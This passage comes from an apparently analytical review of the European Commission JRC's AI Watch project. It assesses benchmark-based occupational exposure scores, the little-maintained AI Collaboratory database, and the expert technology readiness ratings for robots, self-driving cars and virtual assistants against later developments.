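To check the document counts, Tolan and colleagues compared them with how often people searched for each benchmark on Google. The rank correlation was 0.43. More than 80% of the benchmarks had a search interest of zero or close to it, and the correlation rose to 0.68 when the zeros were excluded. These results moderately support using AITopics to measure attention, but the comparison might not reveal the problem with ordinary words, since people search for those too.

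They also compared the exposure scores with three others. The correlation was 0.307 with a score based on a questionnaire about which work tasks suit machine learning, 0.372 with one based on the overlap between patents and job descriptions, and 0.455 with that of Felten and his co-authors, whose method was the most similar. All three correlations were statistically significant, but an occupation's ranking would often depend on which of the four scores a policymaker used. Closer agreement would not have shown that any of the scores was right, because all four were forecasts. The researchers noted that there was very little evidence of companies actually using AI to test them against.

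### Attention, progress and chatbots

The two papers warn that research intensity does not indicate progress. Breakthroughs don't always come where most people are working, and a popular line of research may be a dead end. Yet the 2021 article also assumes that high intensity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress that can lead to real applications in the short term. The ranking needs this assumption because, without it, the score shows only that an occupation uses abilities that attract a lot of AI research.

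There is some support for the assumption that a benchmark's popularity indicates what AI will soon achieve. Machine translation and object recognition attracted a lot of research and then produced widely used products. Tolan and colleagues add that researchers gather where they expect a breakthrough and lose interest in problems that are already solved or still too hard. But in their own data, the share of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, kept growing over the decade, although systems could already read the digits almost perfectly. Researchers also use easy benchmarks to try out new methods, so popularity can be a poor guide to coming advances.

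By 2025 and 2026, researchers could compare exposure scores with actual AI use, for example by sorting chatbot conversations or commercial applications by the work activity they served. Use is broadly heaviest in programming, writing and handling information, where the JRC team expected high exposure, and light in cleaning or waiting at tables. Software developers scored 0.983, near the top of the team's ranking. This is only a rough test, because several rival scores also rank office and technical work high.

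The low rating for social abilities has held up much less well. The 2021 article predicted that AI would leave them largely unaffected in the near future, and suggested that workers who combined them with strong analytical abilities might earn more. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2022) summarised the article and repeated its finding that there was almost no research on social interaction. Chatbots now give advice, tutor pupils, deal with customers and keep people company. Client information workers, a group that includes call-centre staff, scored only 0.412, below blacksmiths and toolmakers at 0.504.

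We think the main reason is that the model counts research on a benchmark only toward the abilities the benchmark strictly requires. Research on a reading test, for example, counts toward comprehension but not social interaction. But developers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people think and want. These models could hold a conversation without much research on social benchmarks. The 2021 article did mention that large language models might affect communication as well as comprehension.

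The rating was partly right, however. Giving written advice is very different from running a hospital ward or calming a frightened patient, and many jobs in the "people" group must also be done in person. Metacognition remains a weakness too, since language models still often give confident answers without the knowledge to support them.

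## What was delivered, and how far it was used

The JRC delivered an online prototype of the AI Collaboratory and two long reports on the maturity of AI technologies. The reports relied on expert judgement instead of the Collaboratory's database, and by 2021 an outside team thought nobody was maintaining the database.

### The promised outputs

The 2020 methodology was a proposal, so not all of it was a firm commitment. The table compares its four yearly outputs with the evidence that they appeared.

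| Proposed in 2020 | Evidence of delivery | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A database, updated every year | An online prototype with 6,720 results in November 2019 | Whether the JRC updated it later |
| A report on the evolution of AI | Reports on technology readiness in 2020 and 2022 | Whether there were others |
| A workshop at an AI conference | A paper for the 2020 workshop | Whether this workshop and later ones took place |
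| A workshop at the JRC | A plan for autumn 2020 | Whether it ever took place |

Desruelle and colleagues gave the prototype's web address in their report on 2019. They described the platform as open and collaborative but did not say how many people outside the project had contributed. A presentation for a 2020 winter school, posted on the AI Watch website (AI Watch, 2022), repeats the November 2019 counts of systems, tasks and results. The slides may have been made only a few weeks after the counts, so the unchanged figures are not evidence that the database had stopped growing.

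There is less evidence about the workshops. Desruelle and colleagues list a paper about the AI Collaboratory for the conference workshop, and date the conference to August 2020 instead of June. That suggests the preparations were well under way, but their report covers 2019, so it cannot be used to confirm that the workshop took place. At the JRC workshop, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted participants to discuss how the database could help policymakers judge what AI would soon be able to do, and how to make its interface simple enough for everyone. These are basic design questions, so the team evidently did not consider the tool finished.

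AI Watch lists six publications on its page about the evolution of AI technology, including a readiness report and the study of benchmark communities. It describes none of them as a yearly report based on the AI Collaboratory. The list seems to leave out the second readiness report, though, so the absence of a yearly report is weak evidence that none was published.

Policymakers might also have seen results from the database in the AI Watch Index, which Desruelle and colleagues said would draw on all of AI Watch's activities. The 2021 edition has 22 indicators in five groups, one of them headed "technology". We cannot tell from the heading alone whether any of that group's figures came from the AI Collaboratory.

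### Rating readiness and generality together

The readiness reports came closest to the yearly expert assessment the JRC had proposed. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) rated 12 technologies, from expert systems to virtual assistants. On the nine-step TRL scale, 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory, 7 that a prototype has worked in real operating conditions, and 9 that the finished product has worked in actual use.

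They argued that a single TRL for machine translation, for example, would be meaningless without a description of what the system had to translate. For each technology they therefore defined several levels of generality, looked for evidence in research papers and commercial products, and gave each level its own TRL. They plotted the results on what they called a readiness-versus-generality chart, with generality on the horizontal axis and TRL on the vertical.

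Home-cleaning robots, for example, received a TRL of 9 at the first level because robots that vacuum floors or clean windows were already on sale. At the second level, a robot still does only one job but has to handle varied objects, as in folding laundry or ironing. This level received a 3, since researchers had prototypes for these two jobs but robots could not yet make a bed. The third level, one robot that does many different chores, received a 1. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted that manufacturers were adding video calls and voice assistants to their vacuum cleaners rather than teaching them to handle objects.

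The charts were also meant to help with forecasting. A steep drop from one level to the next suggested that researchers still needed a fundamental advance, whereas a gentle slope suggested that ordinary development might be enough. But the slope depends on how the levels are defined, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose we add a level for vacuum cleaners that can pick up socks and rate it TRL 6. The ratings for cleaning robots would change from 9, 3, 1 to 9, 6, 3, 1, and the chart would look more promising even though no robot had improved.

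They also used the charts to criticise research funding. Many European calls for proposals ask for a particular technology readiness level (TRL). Researchers can reach a high level by solving a narrow version of a problem in a carefully chosen setting, but the result may be of little use elsewhere.

### Who checked the ratings

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated the technologies themselves, with help from other experts, and wrote that an independent panel had thoroughly evaluated the results. Of the 16 specialists they name, ten worked at Hernández-Orallo's university in Valencia, four at the European Commission and two elsewhere. The panel had relevant expertise in areas such as speech recognition and planning, but we would not call it independent.

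The team recommended using a larger group, more training and a formal procedure in future, such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The second edition did not follow this advice. In *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) thank the same panel except for one member, and another member had become a co-author.

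The second edition added four technologies: image and sound generation, large models that combine text with other media, logistics robots, and inspection and maintenance robots. A short section covers risks such as privacy violations and discrimination, which do not lower a TRL directly but can delay a technology's development. The edition revised the assessment of self-driving cars in the most detail and left the ratings for cleaning robots and virtual assistants unchanged.

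| Technology and level | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Home-cleaning robots** | | |
| One job, such as vacuuming | 9 | 9 |
| One job with varied objects | 3 | 3 |
| General cleaning | 1 | 1 |
| **Self-driving cars** | | |
| Level 2: the driver supervises | 9 | 9 |
| Level 3: the driver takes over when asked | 5–7 in the chart's caption, 8 in the text | 5–9, average 7 |
| Level 4: no driver needed under set conditions | 5–7 | 4–7, usually 5 |
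| Level 5: no driver needed under any conditions | 1–3 | Up to 4 |
| **Virtual assistants** | | |
| Written questions on one subject | 9 | 9 |
| Spoken questions on many subjects | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| Open-ended conversation, anticipating the user's needs | 1–3 | 1–3 |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not rate every technology by the same rule. For cleaning robots that handle objects, they used the best existing case, although other jobs at that level were less advanced. For level 3 cars, they used an average in 2022, although they gave one such system, Honda's for traffic jams, a TRL of 9. Using the best case would have raised the level 3 rating from 7 to 9, so the ratings of the two technologies are not fully comparable.

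### Self-driving cars and Waymo

In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote under level 4 that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, was testing prototypes in limited conditions, such as dry weather. Under level 5, they wrote that its cars were driving around Arizona with nobody behind the wheel, but they still rated that level only 1 to 3. The Arizona cars also belonged under level 4, since they worked only within a limited area.

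Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020, two months before the JRC published the first report. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called the service one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far. But they also wrote that no commercial level 4 systems existed, because the necessary laws were missing, and gave level 4 a TRL of 4 to 7. That range may have been fair for most companies' systems, but it was too low for Waymo's.

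By late 2026, Waymo had extended its driverless service to several other American cities, and its own safety analyses showed fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. We would give driverless taxis a TRL of 9 in the cities they serve. Level 5, which requires a car to drive itself under any conditions, is still some way off.

Waymo's progress also shows a weakness in the chart. Its generality axis uses the car industry's six levels of driving automation, which mainly describe how much the driver has to do. A car that parks itself in one specially equipped car park is at level 4, and so is a taxi that serves a whole city. Waymo could therefore expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to many cities without moving along the axis. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2022, when they explained that the same parking system could be at level 4 by day and level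 3 at night, and warned readers to treat the levels as a simplification.

### The missed jump in virtual assistants

The ratings for virtual assistants went out of date faster. The most general level covers assistants that can discuss any subject, understand irony and learn the user's routines. Both reports placed it at the research stage, with a TRL of 1 to 3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year of the second report, and open-ended conversation quickly became an ordinary consumer product. The first chatbots of this kind did not meet the whole definition, because they did little to learn routines or anticipate needs, but the rating was clearly too low.

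Virtual assistants were also the only technology for which the team reconstructed earlier charts, for 2000 and 2010. Research on conversational assistants was at about TRL 1 to 3 in the 1990s. Google's voice search and IBM's question-answering system Watson followed in the 2000s, and products such as Siri and Amazon Echo brought the middle level to between 7 and 9 in the 2010s. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected such a series to be more reliable than a single chart. The series showed one level maturing over about twenty years, which would not have led anyone to expect the next level to mature so suddenly.

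They mentioned that heavy investment might be moving the most general level up quickly. But the chart dropped steeply just before that level, which by their own reading suggested a long wait. The chart for self-driving cars was flatter, and that technology advanced as they expected. Two cases are too few to judge the rule, but we would not base a forecast on the shape of a chart alone.

### Why the database did not feed the ratings

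The proposed method was to place technologies on the TRL scale using data from the AI Collaboratory. In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explained that they had asked experts instead, and that the ratings therefore lacked quantitative evidence. Benchmarks had influenced some ratings. The researchers left the systematic link between the database and the TRLs "for future work", partly because of the labour involved.

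They did sketch how the link might work. A result in a simulated environment, such as an Atari game, could count as evidence for a TRL of 5 or 6. A test platform for self-driving cars could support a 7. A good result on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, could support an 8 if the competition used real cases.

It is hard to decide how good a benchmark result has to be for a given TRL. A face-recognition system that identifies 70% of the people in a benchmark, for example, could be useful enough for a TRL of 7 in some applications. But if most of its errors occur in noisy pictures, it may reach TRL 7 only for clear ones, which is a lower level of generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested requiring a much higher score, such as 99%, but added that even then a system might be adapted to the test and fail on the real problem.

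We doubt that any single threshold would work. Recognising 99% of faces is more than enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would be a disaster. A TRL depends on how serious mistakes are in a particular use, and the AI Collaboratory's records of systems, tests and conditions had no obvious place for that information.

The 2022 report repeats this discussion almost word for word, including the hope of developing the idea in future work. In those two years, the JRC published a second round of expert ratings but did not connect them to its data. This is the clearest gap between the method and its results. The database was supposed to give the experts evidence that policymakers could check. Without that evidence, a reader who disagrees with a rating can only consult the literature or ask another expert.

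### An outside verdict on the database

Blagec and colleagues considered the AI Collaboratory as a source for their knowledge graph, a large network of linked facts about AI tasks and benchmarks. Their data ran to August 2021. They judged the AI Collaboratory and a website called State of the Art AI to be the most comprehensive and advanced alternatives to Papers with Code. They liked the AI Collaboratory's hierarchy of tasks and mentioned a feature that showed all the results for a broad area, such as language processing, in one chart. But they found that Papers with Code already contained the relevant data, and that the AI Collaboratory did not seem to be actively maintained.

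The overlap is expected because the JRC took much of its data from Papers with Code. Blagec and colleagues also copied data from Papers with Code, but made their own copy more useful by improving it. Two experts spent several months sorting tasks into a hierarchy and cleaning up the names of metrics. The original data contained more than 800 metric names, with over 60 variants for some metrics. The finished resource had 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets. This was about four times as many results as the AI Collaboratory had in 2019, although Papers with Code had grown in the meantime.

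Blagec and colleagues were the kind of users the JRC had hoped to attract. They worked on the same problem, needed the same data and were willing to contribute months of labour, yet they had no reason to use the AI Collaboratory instead of its source. One team's verdict does not show how many people used the AI Collaboratory, and policymakers might have valued its charts more than researchers did.

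In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected the Commission's support to save the project from the early end that many similar projects meet. About a year later, while AI Watch was still running, the database looked inactive to outsiders. The Commission's support could keep an institution and its web pages going, but somebody still had to import new results, correct them and persuade researchers to take part. The published plans do not specify how many staff would do this.

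### What remains online

In a May 2026 copy of its *AI Collaboratory* page, AI Watch still said that the tool "is being created". It was also still describing the tool as under development in August 2026, more than three years after the original service ended. A visitor cannot tell from these pages whether the prototype, which had its own web address, still works or when anyone last updated its data.

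The JRC's newer work under the AI Watch name has different priorities. AI Watch's *AI uptake* page, updated in November 2025, is about how quickly schools, research organisations and companies are adopting AI. It refers to the "proven methodologies" of the original AI Watch and lists its key elements as mapping industry, research and investment, and monitoring particular sectors. Neither measures what AI systems can do. Both continue the economic parts of AI Watch, for which the JRC had clearer units to count, such as firms and euros.

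### Later work on abilities

The idea of measuring AI by its abilities outlasted the database, mostly through the same people. Hernández-Orallo brought it to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, in the chapter that presents 14 abilities. In 2025 the OECD published its *AI Capability Indicators*, which use nine five-level scales, including language, vision and social interaction. Like the JRC's work, they are meant to describe AI in terms that policymakers can compare with human abilities, but this similarity does not show that they came from AI Watch.

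*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, has a closer connection, since Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo were among the researchers. They rated test questions on 18 scales according to how much of each ability or kind of knowledge they demand. They then estimated a language model's ability on each scale from the level of demand at which the model succeeds about half the time. Several scales, such as those for attention, metacognition and mind modelling, have names very similar to those on the JRC's list.

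This comes much closer to the original ambition than a collection of leaderboard scores could. Zhou and colleagues knew which questions each model had answered correctly, and they had a description of what made each question hard. They got this information by running language models, each of which can attempt almost any written question, on questions from existing benchmarks. Researchers could not have done the same in 2019 with the many specialised systems in the AI Collaboratory, because an image classifier, for example, could not attempt a translation test.
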